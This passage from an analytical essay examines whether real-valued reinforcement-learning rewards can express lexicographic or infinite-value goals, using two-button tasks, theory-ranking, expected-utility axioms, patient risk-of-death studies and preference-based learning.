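Alexander's argument has received few published responses, and none appears to examine Proposition 5 or the surgeon example directly. Researchers working on closely related problems have mostly not used it. For example, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops MDPs with lexicographic rewards, does not cite his paper.

*Scalar reward is not enough* makes the related argument that a single number cannot represent a lexicographic order. This is true if both criteria vary continuously, as blood pressure and pain might. If the criteria are whole-number counts of deaths (d) and complications (c), the penalty d + c/(c + 1) does represent the order, and a problem arises only when rewards have to be added together.

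Alexander returned to the choice of number system in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written with Arthur Paul Pedersen. They asked whether versions of reinforcement learning with whole-number, rational and real rewards are equivalent. They found the general problem too complicated, left it open, and instead studied the difference between deterministic and random agents and environments.

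Their test for converting agents from one version to another depends only on order. If one agent earns more than another before the conversion, it must also earn more afterwards, however small the margin. The test compares agents' total rewards, so it does not contradict the earlier definition of accurate measurement. However, it does not require the fixed gap that Proposition 5 depends on.

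## Two buttons and a ranking of mathematical theories

Alexander argues that a very large finite reward can't always replace an infinite one, even for a designer who wants a reward that is good enough rather than exactly right. The difference seems not to matter when an agent chooses between two buttons that give pleasure. The agent will prefer a button worth a million units to one worth 0.1 units, just as it would if the first button gave infinite pleasure. But the difference does matter in a task where the agent has to wait longer and longer for the large reward.

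### Red and blue

The agent can press a red button or a blue one. Red always gives a reward of 1. Blue gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of 2 (its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and no reward on its other presses. Alexander sets the infinite reward at ω, the first of the infinite ordinals, which continue the count after all the whole numbers.

If the designer replaces ω with 1,000,000, blue is far better at first. Its first 1,024 presses include 11 rewards, totalling 11 million, while red would give 1,024. But the wait doubles after every reward. After press 2¹⁹ (524,288), the agent needs another 524,288 presses to get 1,000,000, nearly twice what red would give over the same time. After press 2²⁰ (1,048,576), it needs another 1,048,576 presses, over which red would give 48,576 more than blue. Every later wait is worse, so an agent that simply adds up its rewards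 should switch to red for good at this point.

This task has only three different rewards, so Proposition 5, which requires an infinite list of outcomes, does not apply. The finite version fails because small rewards add up, just as enough complications outweigh a death.

Alexander presents the environment as non-Markov, since the next payment depends on how many times the agent has already pressed blue. Adding that count to the state turns the task into an MDP, and the agent still switches to red at the same press. The difficulty arises because the count, and with it the wait, can grow without limit. In a task with finitely many states, a designer who knows the probabilities can often calculate a large enough payment.

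### Discounting and growing payments

Discounting makes the agent give up much sooner. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of red presses is worth 100, and a reward n presses away is worth 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ times its size. After press 512, the next reward of a million is 512 presses away and worth about 5,900. After press 1,024, it is 1,024 presses away and worth about 34, so the agent switches to red.

Alexander expects critics to suggest payments that grow, such as 1,000,000 × 2ʲ at press 2ʲ. The agent then earns an average of 2,000,000 per press over each wait between payments, and an agent that doesn't discount never switches. The table compares this scheme with two fixed payments.

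| Size of each blue payment | Switches to red, no discounting | Switches to red, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | after press 1,048,576 | after press 1,024 |
| 1,000,000,000 | after press 1,073,741,824 | after press 2,048 |
| 1,000,000 × the number of the press | never | after press 2,048 |

With discounting, the growing payments keep the agent on blue for only one more payment than the fixed million did. To keep it there after press 2,048, the next payment must be about 86 billion, and the one after that about 75 billion billion. In theory, a designer can make payments grow this fast, but must then fit them to the discount factor as well as to the waits.

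Alexander replies that his critics are hard-coding the correct actions into the reward function. He argues that they can do so only because people can completely understand the two-button task, and that such engineering would soon become intractable in the environments where AGI would be useful. He has a point, because a designer who uses ω needs to know only that a blue payment is worth more than any number of red ones, while a designer of growing payments must also know how long the waits will be.

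A designer might try to avoid this by measuring each wait as it happens. Suppose each blue reward is 2 points for every step since the last one. Without discounting, an agent that presses only blue averages 2 points per step, and one that presses only red averages 1. But an agent can do better by pressing red many times before each blue reward, because every red press earns 1 point immediately and adds 2 to the next blue reward. The longer it delays, the closer its average gets to 3 and the fewer blue rewards it collects. Counting only blue presses toward the wait would fix this, but the designer would then have to know in advance which button matters.

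### Waiting for ever

With truly infinite rewards and no limit on its lifetime, the agent never gives up on blue. At one press per second, the wait after press 2²⁰ lasts about 12 days and the wait after press 2³⁰ about 34 years. After press 2⁵⁹, it lasts about 18 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. This holds even if there is a high risk that somebody switches the agent off first, because even a tiny probability of an infinite reward has an infinite expected value.

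Alexander treats this patience as correct and the finite agent as misled. He is right if a blue payment is worth more than any number of red ones, as his example stipulates. But a designer who watched the agent forgo red for 34 years might decide that a blue payment was worth a large but finite number of red ones. In that case some finite reward was correct, and the agent should have switched. A large finite reward can't replace an infinite one when the designer means infinite, but the two-button task gives no reason to think that anything is worth an infinite reward.

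### Theories that prove each other consistent

In Alexander's other main example, meant for readers who doubt the surgeon's list, an agent earns rewards for writing mathematical theories. Here logicians can prove that a suitable endless list exists.

The agent types out a theory, which is a set of axioms. When it signals that it has finished, it receives applause according to the theory's strength, or tomatoes if the theory is inconsistent, meaning that the axioms lead to a contradiction. The ranking by strength relies on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. If one theory proves that another is consistent, Alexander counts it as significantly stronger. He builds an endless list as follows:

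- x₀ is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
- x₁ is x₀ plus the statement that x₀ is consistent.
- x₂ is x₁ plus the statement that x₁ is consistent, and so on.
- y is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that all the theories x₀, x₁, x₂, … are consistent together.

Each theory on the list proves the consistency of the one before, and y proves the consistency of them all, so Proposition 5 applies.

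Such work is hard to judge because no program can decide for every theory whether it is consistent. Alexander therefore suggests that the agent submit theories in the language of Peano arithmetic, each with a proof in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, that it is consistent. A program can check these proofs, and the ranking still contains the endless list under this restriction. The program would also have to compare the theories' strength. It can't do this for every pair of theories, but on Alexander's list it can determine each theory's rank from its position.

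Shrinking gaps between rewards are less of a problem here than in surgery, since the applause contains no noise. A reward of i/(i + 1) for xᵢ and 2 for y ranks everything correctly. But the gaps matter if writing takes time. Suppose each added axiom takes one step, γ is 0.99, and the agent has not thought of y. Its best plan is to stop at x₉ or x₁₀, which tie. If the reward for xᵢ were simply i, the best plan would be to stop at x₉₉ or x₁₀₀, but no finite reward would be high enough for y. The two formulas rank the xᵢ identically but lead the agent to stop at different theories, so Alexander's complaint that real-valued rewards can mislead has some force even in mathematics.

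### From unscorable tasks to general intelligence

Alexander accepts that readers may find the theory-writing task contrived. He compares it with the contrived programs used to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Contrived examples are fair in that proof, and equally fair against the claim that real-valued rewards can express every task, because a single exception refutes a universal claim. But the title of his paper predicts what a training method will probably produce, and one odd exception is much weaker evidence against a method's prospects.

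Alexander bases the forecast on the idea that an AGI should be able to attempt non-Archimedean tasks, even if it performs them badly. The forecast also needs to assume that a system can attempt a task only if its training rewards mirrored the structure of that task. Alexander doesn't defend this assumption, and it is hard to believe. Natural selection favoured human ancestors by the number of offspring they raised, which is a whole number, yet some of their descendants study the consistency of arithmetic. A system can likewise learn a skill on tasks with ordinary scores and use it on a task that nobody has scored. For example, anyone can give a language model the theory-writing task in a sentence, without any reward.

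The argument is stronger if AGI means an agent that learns its goals only through a reward signal and must be able to pursue any goal sent that way. An agent that accepts only real numbers could not receive ω, so by definition it would not be an AGI. But few people mean this by AGI, and a designer could get around the restriction by stating the goal in words.

Alexander's later paper *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021) also connects an ability with a reward for using it. Silver and his co-authors had conjectured that sufficiently good reinforcement learning agents are a path to AGI. Alexander replied that AGI should be able to design such agents, since people can, and asked whether any environment gives agents an incentive to do so. Even if none does, an agent might still learn the skill from other tasks, such as programming and mathematics.

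### Mathematics learned from plain numbers

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its task. Each state is an unfinished proof, and each action is a proof step with a reward of −1, so the shortest proof has the highest return. If a proof splits into separate parts, the return is the lowest among the parts instead of their sum. Parts of 3, 5 and 8 steps therefore give −8, not −16, which encourages the agent to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

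This reward does not depend on a theorem's depth or strength. Even so, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Some of its ability came from earlier training, first on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. But its success rate on unseen problems kept rising during reinforcement learning.

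Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematics also requires people to build new theories. AlphaProof's results are good evidence that plain rewards can teach a system to prove theorems, but they do not test whether it could invent the theories in Alexander's task.

The usual reward for language models in mathematics is even simpler, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines it as 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 announcement that a general-purpose language model had reached gold-medal level at that year's Olympiad.

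OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing research problems, all from an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. A group of about 10,000 agents running on a newer internal model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

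Neither announcement describes the rewards used in training. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's earlier o1 model as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning improves reasoning, and TechSpot describes the Navier–Stokes project as part of a growing effort to train models on pass-fail signals. Real-valued rewards therefore probably played a large part, but outsiders cannot separate their effect from the effect of the training text. These systems make it very hard to argue that real-valued training rewards prevent a system from attempting abstract mathematics, and Alexander asks only for an attempt. They do not settle whether reinforcement learning will lead to AGI.

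Outside checks on the 2026 results are still incomplete. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI posed 4,000 problems, in fields including logic, and claimed to have solved at least 372. Only 127 of the solutions came with code a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they do not match. Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a correct solution.

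A dispute about a later result shows a different weakness in pass-fail rewards. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The physicists who reviewed the claim, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to tell whether the proof establishes the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak, so the physicists devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless other results accompany it. If any valid proof earned a reward of 1, a system would receive the same reward for proving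 a weaker theorem as for proving the intended one, and making the reward infinite would not change that.

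## A small gain against a small risk of death

Finite rewards can't represent the preferences of someone who refuses to risk death for a tiny gain, however small the chance of death. This is true even though the gamble, unlike the surgeon's list and the two buttons, involves nothing endless. Always refusing makes sense if death is infinitely bad, but most people's other choices suggest that they don't see death that way.

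### Two cents, one cent and death

Almost everyone prefers two cents to one cent, and one cent to dying. Suppose a person can trade one cent for a gamble that pays two cents but carries a probability p of death. Many people would say they would refuse however small p is, because no risk to their life is worth a cent.

No finite penalty for death leads to this refusal. If one cent is worth 1, two cents are worth 2 and death is worth −M, the expected value of the gamble is 2(1 − p) − pM. This is more than 1 whenever p is below 1/(M + 2). With M = 1,000,000, an agent takes the gamble at a risk of one in two million. Raising M lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

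The example is a standard objection to one of the axioms of expected utility theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem has four axioms:

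- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a mixture of A and C is better than a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

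In all these mixtures, both lotteries have a probability above zero. Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a real-valued utility so that the preferred of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

Now let A be two cents, B one cent and C death. Some mixtures of A and C, such as an even chance of two cents or death, are certainly worse than one cent. But for the person who always refuses, no mixture of A and C is better than one cent, so the preference violates continuity, though it is compatible with the other three axioms.

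### Utilities with more than one number

According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that people whose preferences satisfy the three axioms other than continuity still maximise expected utility, but the utility of an outcome can be a vector, an ordered list of numbers. They compare these vectors lexicographically, like pairs under the deaths-first rule. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility.

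The example with the cents needs only two entries. Let death be (−1, 0), one cent (0, 1) and two cents (0, 2). The expected utility of a lottery is the average of each entry, weighted by probability. The gamble therefore has expected utility (−p, 2(1 − p)), and keeping the cent has expected utility (0, 1). The gamble's first entry, −p, is less than 0 for any positive p, so the person always refuses. If two gambles carry exactly the same risk of death, the person prefers the one with the higher expected payment.

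The second entry for death is arbitrary, so a death has no definite value in cents. Replacing (−1, 0) with (−1, −500) or even (−1, 500) changes no preferences, because the second entry matters only when two lotteries have the same risk of death, and the replacement then affects both equally.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* states Hausner's theorem for vectors of finite length, which are enough for any finite set of outcomes. An endless series of outcomes, each infinitely worse than the one before, would need an infinitely long vector.

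### From utilities to rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility to each outcome, but a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward at every step. The reward hypothesis is that such rewards can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues work out which axioms this requires.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a real-valued utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility from that step. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

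To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same extra step t before each of two lotteries multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. For example, if γ(t) is 1, an agent facing two equally likely futures doesn't care which one the extra step delays.

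With all five axioms, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the return from the first section, except that the discount factor can vary. Bowling and colleagues prove that suitable rewards and discount factors exist if and only if the preferences satisfy the five axioms.

A designer can often work around a violation of the fifth axiom. Suppose the goal is to give a patient a different drug from last month's. No reward based only on this month's drug will work, but the designer can fix this by including last month's drug in the observation.

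If an agent must refuse every risk of death for a small gain, however small the risk, its preferences violate continuity. Real-valued utilities can't represent these preferences even when they are assigned to complete histories, so extra memory does not help. However, the theorem covers preferences between all possible lotteries, and a particular task may contain only a few of them. In such a task, a finite penalty for death can still lead to the right choices.

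The theorem also assumes that a goal depends only on the histories that a policy produces. Someone who cares whether a surgeon intended a death or merely foresaw it may have a goal that this framework doesn't cover. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates such assumptions from the axioms about preferences and calls for more work on the alternatives.

### The case against infinite badness

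Many people who would refuse to risk their lives for a cent will drive across town to save ten dollars. If the drive adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death, anyone who knows this and still thinks the trip is worthwhile places a finite value of less than $100 million on avoiding death.

People may therefore refuse to gamble for a cent more because the gain is so small than because of how they value death. Two cents are barely worth the effort of considering the offer, and few people can picture a one-in-a-trillion risk except as a small but real danger. The continuity axiom allows the risk to be even smaller. Most people seem willing to accept a more familiar risk of death for a larger gain.

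Medicine would be almost impossible without such trades. Every cancer drug carries some risk of death, but an infinite penalty for death would still allow one if leaving the cancer untreated were more likely to kill the patient. It would rule out a drug that relieves nausea but adds a tiny risk of death and does not prolong life, however severe the nausea was.

The penalty would also let tiny differences in risk override any benefit. Suppose one treatment leaves the patient bedridden and another restores full health. If the second has a risk of death higher by one in a trillion, the agent must choose the first. It can consider recovery only when the risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens if they vary continuously, so in practice it would only minimize the risk of death.

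The agent's choices would depend on differences in risk too small for anyone to measure. By the earlier formula for the number of trials, distinguishing a 1% risk from a risk higher by one in a trillion would take around 10²² patients, about a trillion times the number of people alive. With any realistic amount of data, estimation errors would often determine which treatment the agent chose.

### Three replies

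Some prohibitions may be meant as absolute. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to provide organs for five others, and many would keep the rule whatever the benefit. This rule forbids an action, and the surgeon can always obey it by not operating, whereas nobody can obey a rule against taking any risk of death. A designer can enforce a ban on an action without an infinite penalty by removing it from the agent's options.

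Small probabilities can be a problem even for a ban on actions. A surgeon who must never operate without consent can't be certain that the signature on a consent form is genuine. If any doubt were enough to forbid an operation, the surgeon could never operate.

A second reply is that observed risk-taking doesn't show what is right. People who drive across town for ten dollars may be careless, or may never have thought about the risk. Bowling and colleagues similarly argue, in response to psychological research on irrational choices, that stating a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it. Risking one's own life also differs from imposing the risk on someone else, as a surgeon or a designer does.

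The reply works against anyone who tries to derive the correct penalty from traffic statistics, but less well against considered choices. A patient with a painful hip may hear a full explanation of the risks, think for a month and still want the operation. Anyone who believes death is infinitely bad has to explain what mistake this patient has made.

Finally, a designer can put safety first without believing that death is infinitely bad. The designer may not trust a machine to make trade-offs, or may want a rule that inspectors can check more easily than a set of weights. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives axioms for such an order and is motivated by critical safety requirements.

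This is the most convincing of the three replies, but the order has the same effect whatever the designer's reasons. The order suits a factory robot that can stop completely whenever a person comes near, because the robot then has many equally safe ways to do its work. In medicine, almost every decision slightly changes the risk of death, so the second criterion would hardly ever matter.

### Risks that patients accept

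Medical researchers have asked patients about similar gambles with gains much larger than a cent. The usual method is the standard gamble, in which patients say how much risk of immediate death they would accept in exchange for perfect health. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* links this method to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

The continuity axiom implies that there is a break-even risk of death, p, at which a person is indifferent between staying in their present condition and taking a gamble that leads to either perfect health or death. If perfect health is 1 point better than their present condition and death is M points worse, then M = (1 − p)/p. For a patient who would accept a risk of up to 10%, M is 9. For a patient who would accept a risk of only up to 1%, M is 99.

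*What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV* (Murray, Kratka and colleagues, 2019) asked 200 people in Boston, nearly all of them on drugs that kept the virus under control, about a treatment that would kill some patients and cure the rest. After two practice questions illustrated with 100 cartoon figures, they gave the highest chance of death, out of 100, that they would accept. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson's disease understanding patient preferences* (Bernhardt, Oeller and colleagues, 2024) put a similar question to 38 patients with Parkinson's disease and 49 with multiple system atrophy, a related disease that progresses faster and is always fatal.

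For *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration*, Hathi, MacKay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 51 people whom a surgeon had treated for skin cancer or precancerous growths on the head or neck. The researchers asked them to imagine choosing between an operation to remove an eye and a drug that would save the eye but might kill them.

Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, used a choice experiment instead. In each of eight questions, 176 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, chose between two imaginary treatments for a friend in a similar situation. The treatments differed in time until relapse, limits on daily life, and risks of hospitalization and death. From these choices, the researchers estimated the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given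 benefit.

| Study | Benefit | Risk of death accepted | Least willing patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Cure for HIV | 10% (median) | 18% accepted none |
| Bernhardt and colleagues, multiple system atrophy | Cure | 1% (median) | A quarter accepted 0.001% or less |
| Bernhardt and colleagues, Parkinson's disease | Cure | 0.055% (median) | A quarter accepted 0.001% or less |
| Hathi and colleagues | Keeping an eye | 40.6% (mean) | 14% accepted none |
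| Sutphin and colleagues | Two more years without relapse | Up to 8%, among the 65% who made trade-offs | 28% accepted no increase |

The answers vary widely, even among people with the same disease. In the HIV survey, 26% said they would accept a risk of death above 50%. AJMC's *Understanding Why HIV-Positive Individuals Would or Would Not Risk Their Lives* reports that almost a quarter of the 22 people interviewed would risk near-certain death for a cure. At the other extreme, a participant quoted in *I would really want to know that they had my back*, a study of transgender women's views on HIV cure research, said, "Anything besides death I'll deal with."

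These questions were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when the risk is real. Of the 179 people who gave Murray and colleagues a maximum acceptable risk, 24 contradicted what they had said about a 1% or 99% risk.

### What a refusal means

A patient who would accept even a small risk of death for a benefit other than survival does not treat death as infinitely bad. By this test, most patients in these studies put a finite value on avoiding death. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the patient might accept a smaller risk. Someone who refuses a 1% risk of death for a cure may have an M of 100 or 1,000, or may regard death as infinitely bad.

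The studies could not distinguish these possibilities. Hathi and colleagues lowered the risk in steps of ten percentage points, so they would have recorded a patient who accepted 5% but not 10% as accepting none. The lowest risk above zero in the myeloma study was 1%. Murray and colleagues asked for a chance out of 100, so a person who would accept one in 10,000 may well have answered 0. Even a study with much smaller risks could not prove that somebody would refuse every risk above zero.

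The number of refusers also depends on how researchers count them. In the myeloma study, only 10 of the 176 patients chose the treatment with the lower risk of death all eight times. The 28% figure comes from a statistical model that sorted patients by their pattern of choices. An earlier version of the model put 53% in a group where only the risk of death clearly affected patients' choices.

Sutphin and colleagues could not rule out that some patients simplified the task by looking only at the risk of death. Patients without a four-year college degree were more likely to be in the 28%, which fits this explanation. But older patients were also more likely to be in the 28%, and they might have had less to gain from a longer time until relapse.

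Some people also refuse when researchers ask them to give up part of their remaining life for better health. Fridman (2024) reports that 21% of 296 people with HIV would not give up even one day for a cure. Treating death as infinitely bad doesn't easily explain this, since everyone dies eventually and the trade only brings death forward by a day. Some of these people may have seen little benefit in a cure because their treatment was working, and others may have objected to the question. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, a study of trading years of life for income, likewise notes that a refusal can be a sincere preference or a protest against the exercise.

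In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals*, a survey that also included members of the public, 20% refused to give up any years of life when the alternative was living with the side effects of medication, but only 5% refused when it was living with psychosis. If refusals came from an absolute priority on staying alive, they should not depend on how bad the alternative is. Only five people refused in every scenario.

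Obligations to others may explain some refusals. In *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, 23% of caregivers would give up some of their life to avoid one of the conditions, compared with 46% of other people. Almost all the conditions showed a similar pattern, although few of the differences were statistically significant. The analysis gave every refusal a utility of 0.95, the same as someone who would accept a 5% risk of death. This makes the averages easy to calculate, but it replaces a possibly infinite penalty with an M of 19.

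Other choice experiments give average rates of exchange directly. In *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, 307 people with an irregular heartbeat would accept a risk of severe disability one percentage point higher if their risk of death fell by 0.36 points. One death therefore counted as much as about 2.8 severe disabilities. In *Patients’ Preferences for Surgical Management of Esophageal Cancer*, 97 patients would give up 9.5 percentage points of their chance of surviving five years to lower their risk of lasting digestive symptoms by 30 points.

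Figures like these are a better basis for a finite penalty than a number a programmer made up, but the designer still has to decide whose preferences to use. *Risk taking propensity* asked 100 patients and 20 surgeons whether they would gamble with their remaining life expectancy to avoid a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste. A larger share of surgeons would gamble (45%, compared with 38% of patients), but those surgeons would stake only about 5% of their remaining life expectancy, while the willing patients would stake about 32%.

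## Learning from comparisons instead of numbers

One of the two solutions Alexander suggests is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an expert says which of two courses of events is better and nobody assigns rewards. Alexander writes that this "nicely side-steps" the problem, but he does not explain how. He is right that an expert can rank death below everything else without choosing a number for it. But most current methods convert the expert's comparisons into a real-valued reward, and with the others, someone must still decide how much risk of death is acceptable.

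### From judgements to a policy

The agent follows a policy in an MDP without rewards and produces courses of events, such as six months of treatment for a simulated patient. An expert says which of two courses is better. The agent uses the answers to improve its policy, then produces new courses to compare. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of chess books, in which a commentator marks a move as a blunder or a position as better for White without saying by how much.

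Wirth and colleagues distinguish three things an agent can learn from the answers. It can learn a policy directly, by making the preferred courses more likely. It can learn a preference relation that predicts which of two options the expert would choose. Or it can learn a utility function that gives each course a number, and then maximise that number with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Proposition 5 is a problem only for the utility function. A preference relation assigns no numbers, so it can rank the surgeon's endless list and put death below everything on it. In the two-button task, an expert can likewise say that one more blue payment is better than any number of red ones.

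### The cancer trial without a number for death

To repeat the simulated cancer trial, Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced its reward, including the 60 points for death, with three rules for comparing two courses of treatment:

| What happens to the two patients | Which course is better |
|---|---|
| One lives and one dies | The one in which the patient lives |
| Both die | Neither: the courses are incomparable |
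| Both live | The one with both the lower peak toxicity and the smaller final tumour; otherwise the courses are incomparable |

Suppose two survivors have peak toxicities of 1.5 and 2.0 and final tumour sizes of 0.5 and 0.8. The first course of treatment is better because both its values are lower. If the tumour sizes were swapped, neither course would be better, because the rules don't set how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. The computer applied these rules, so no doctor compared any courses.

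The agent could choose a monthly dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. To compare two doses in a given state, it simulated ten pairs of treatment courses, with one course in each pair starting with each dose and both then following the current policy. If one dose won significantly more of the ten comparisons, the agent recorded it as better in that state. It then fitted a statistical model for each of the six pairs of doses to predict the better dose from tumour size and toxicity. The new policy combined the six predictions into a ranking and chose the top dose. The agent repeated this procedure up to ten times.

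Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, against the four constant doses and a policy of random doses. No random mixture of the constant doses could match the learned policy on average toxicity and tumour size, though a mixture could beat random dosing. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers ranked the policies by death rate without stating the rates, and did not test a policy trained with the −60 reward. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn useful doses without a numerical reward for death, but not that it learns better doses this way than with such a reward.

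### Comparing policies that carry risks

Each policy can lead to many courses of events, so ranking the courses is not enough to rank the policies. Fürnkranz and colleagues propose comparing policies by stochastic dominance, which uses only the order of the courses. One policy dominates another if, for every possible course, it is at least as likely to lead to that course or a better one.

It gives no answer for operation A (1% risk of death, benefit of 10) and operation B (2% risk, benefit of 50).

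| | Operation A | Operation B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a benefit of 10 or more | 99% | 98% |
| Chance of a benefit of 50 | 0% | 98% |

A is better in the first row and B is better in the second, so neither dominates. This happens whenever one treatment offers a better chance of a large benefit but a higher risk of death. Stochastic dominance doesn't require assigning a number to death because it leaves this trade-off undecided.

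*Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) uses a more decisive rule. One policy is better than another if its courses win more often than they lose when courses from the two are paired at random. If we pair a random patient from each operation, B wins 98% of the time, because a survivor of B is always better off than a patient who had A. A wins about 2% of the time, when its patient lives and B's dies, so the agent chooses B.

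The agent would keep choosing B until B's risk of death passed 50%, even if B's benefit were 11 instead of 50. In the example with the cents, it would give up one cent for a gamble on two cents at any risk of death below 50%. An agent that maximises expected reward makes the same choices if two cents are worth 2, one cent is worth 1 and death is worth 0. The agent trained on comparisons therefore acts as if dying were no worse than losing a cent, even though every comparison puts survival first.

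This problem is hard to see in the cancer trial because lower toxicity usually means a larger tumour. Many pairs of survivors are therefore incomparable, so the pairs in which one patient dies carry more weight.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that their rule can also produce cycles. Suppose treatment X always gives a fair recovery, Y gives a good recovery to 55% of patients and kills the rest, and Z gives a poor recovery to 60% and a full one to 40%. Y then beats X 55% of the time, Z beats Y 67% of the time, and X beats Z 60% of the time. To get a ranking despite such cycles, they count how many others each policy beats, but here each treatment beats exactly one other, so all three tie.

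### The second repeat of the trial

Busa-Fekete and colleagues kept the 2012 rules for comparing courses but changed how the agent learns. Their agent searched among whole policies, with doses anywhere between 0 and 1. In each round it drew seven policies, simulated patients until it could pick the best three with enough confidence, and used those three to draw the next seven. Unlike the 2012 study, their study included methods trained on a numerical reward that scored death as −60. Each method could use up to 10,000 simulated patients.

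Patients survived at a higher rate under the preference-based methods than under the reward-based ones when training used fewer than 4,000 patients. But so many patients died that the comparisons carried little information. If 80% of patients die, for example, both patients die in at least 64% of pairs, which makes those pairs incomparable.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore ran the trial again with a lower death rate. For a patient whose tumour size and toxicity add up to 3, the new formula lowers the monthly risk of death from 31% to 3%. The preference-based methods then had the best survival, but their total reward only about matched that of constant or random doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward does not express the real objective.

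This is good evidence against a penalty of −60, but they tried no other penalty, and −600 might have worked. Their printed reward formula also differs from the original. It gives 5 points each for toxicity and tumour size in any month when that measure rises by less than 0.5, while Zhao and colleagues gave 5 points only for a fall of at least 0.5.

### How a finite penalty comes back

Most current methods learn a utility function. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the usual approach, which fits a real-valued reward with a logistic model. If r(x) is the total reward of course x, the probability that an expert prefers x to y is:

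P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The learner looks for the rewards that make the experts' answers most probable.

Suppose experts compare survival with death n times and choose survival every time. If the reward for survival exceeds the reward for death by d, the probability of these answers is [1/(1 + e^−d)]ⁿ. This probability increases with d and never reaches a maximum, so the best-fitting difference is infinite.

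In practice something always stops it. If one expert in 100 slips and chooses death, the best d is ln 99, or about 4.6. If one in 10,000 slips, it is 9.2. Many learners also penalise large rewards to keep the fit stable, a technique called regularisation. With a penalty of λd², where the programmer chooses λ, unanimous answers give these values of d:

| Comparisons, all favouring survival | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
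|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 10.7 |

The experts view death the same way in all four cases. The penalty for death is again a finite number that nobody can justify, and it is harder to notice than −60 because nobody wrote it down.

A larger d would not solve the problem, because d measures how consistently experts agree, not how much is at stake. Experts unanimously prefer health to a mild rash, and a mild rash to death. If experts compare both pairs equally often, the model puts the rash exactly halfway between health and death. The agent would then accept up to a 50% risk of death to avoid a rash that is otherwise certain.

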